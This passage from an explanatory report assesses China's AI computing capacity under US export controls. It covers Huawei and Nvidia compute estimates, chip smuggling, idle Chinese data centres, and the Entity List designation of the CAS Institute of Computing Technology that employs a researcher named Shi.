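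Future output depends on how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer and how much HBM Huawei can obtain. Neither company publishes the numbers needed to calculate it, so outsiders can only estimate ranges. Epoch AI, a research group, compares Huawei and Nvidia mainly by the effective compute each produces. This is better than counting chips, because a count gives a 910B the same weight as the latest Nvidia GPU.

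By a similar measure, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's grows faster. McGuire was responding to people who cite Huawei's progress as a reason to end the controls.

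Both sides of that argument have something at stake. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, when the government introduced the controls, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with him. The interview was partly a reply to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Nvidia earned 26.4 per cent of its revenue from China in the year before the controls, according to Ni, and would like to sell there again. McGuire's figures are easier to test than Huang's phrase because their error can be measured. But they are forecasts for one company, and leave out Cambricon, Alibaba and China's other chip designers.

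### How much computing power China has

Besides the current year's domestic production, China's installed capacity includes domestic chips from earlier years and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally before each ban. Global Times quotes a forecast from TrendForce, a market research firm, that the share of chips from Nvidia, AMD and other outside suppliers in China's AI server market would fall from about 63 per cent in 2024 to about 42 per cent in 2025. This is good evidence that Chinese suppliers were gaining market share at home, but it doesn't show how total capacity changed, because the domestic share can rise simply when imports fall.

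Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's compute capacity. DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) reported in March that Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and others had recently obtained servers containing A100s, more than three years after the United States restricted that chip. A few known purchases prove that restricted chips reach China despite the controls, but they aren't enough to estimate how many.

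In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Many local governments and investors had built data centres without finding customers. A count of all the hardware in China would include these idle machines and omit the computing power that Chinese AI companies rent abroad, so it would not accurately measure what those companies can use.

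*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt at a worldwide comparison. In its data, the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The researchers estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose machines with restricted chips. The study therefore does not establish that China has 15 per cent of all AI computing, and its data is too old to settle an argument about late 2026.

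### The institute on the Entity List

These controls directly affect Shi's employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Computing Technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the institute's addition to the Entity List on 15 December 2022, in *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). The rule itself, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), appeared four days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It also names Cambricon, an AI-chip company that grew out of the institute. The bureau said it listed these organisations because they belonged to, or had close ties with, government bodies that support China's military. OpenSanctions' *Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Computing Technology* still showed the institute as export-controlled in October 2024.

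Shi had joined the institute a year before it was listed. The listing applies to the institute's access to goods, software and technology, and is not an accusation against him. It affects his field because his research relies on large FPGAs, and the leading makers are American.

This gives him an interest in how people see the controls, but it could bias him in either direction. A researcher at a listed institute might exaggerate the damage to argue for ending the restrictions or for more state funding, or exaggerate China's success to argue that the restrictions have failed. A viewer therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting all his estimates in the same direction. Working at the institute could also make him better informed than most commentators about what a Chinese laboratory can still buy, how long it takes and which substitutes work.
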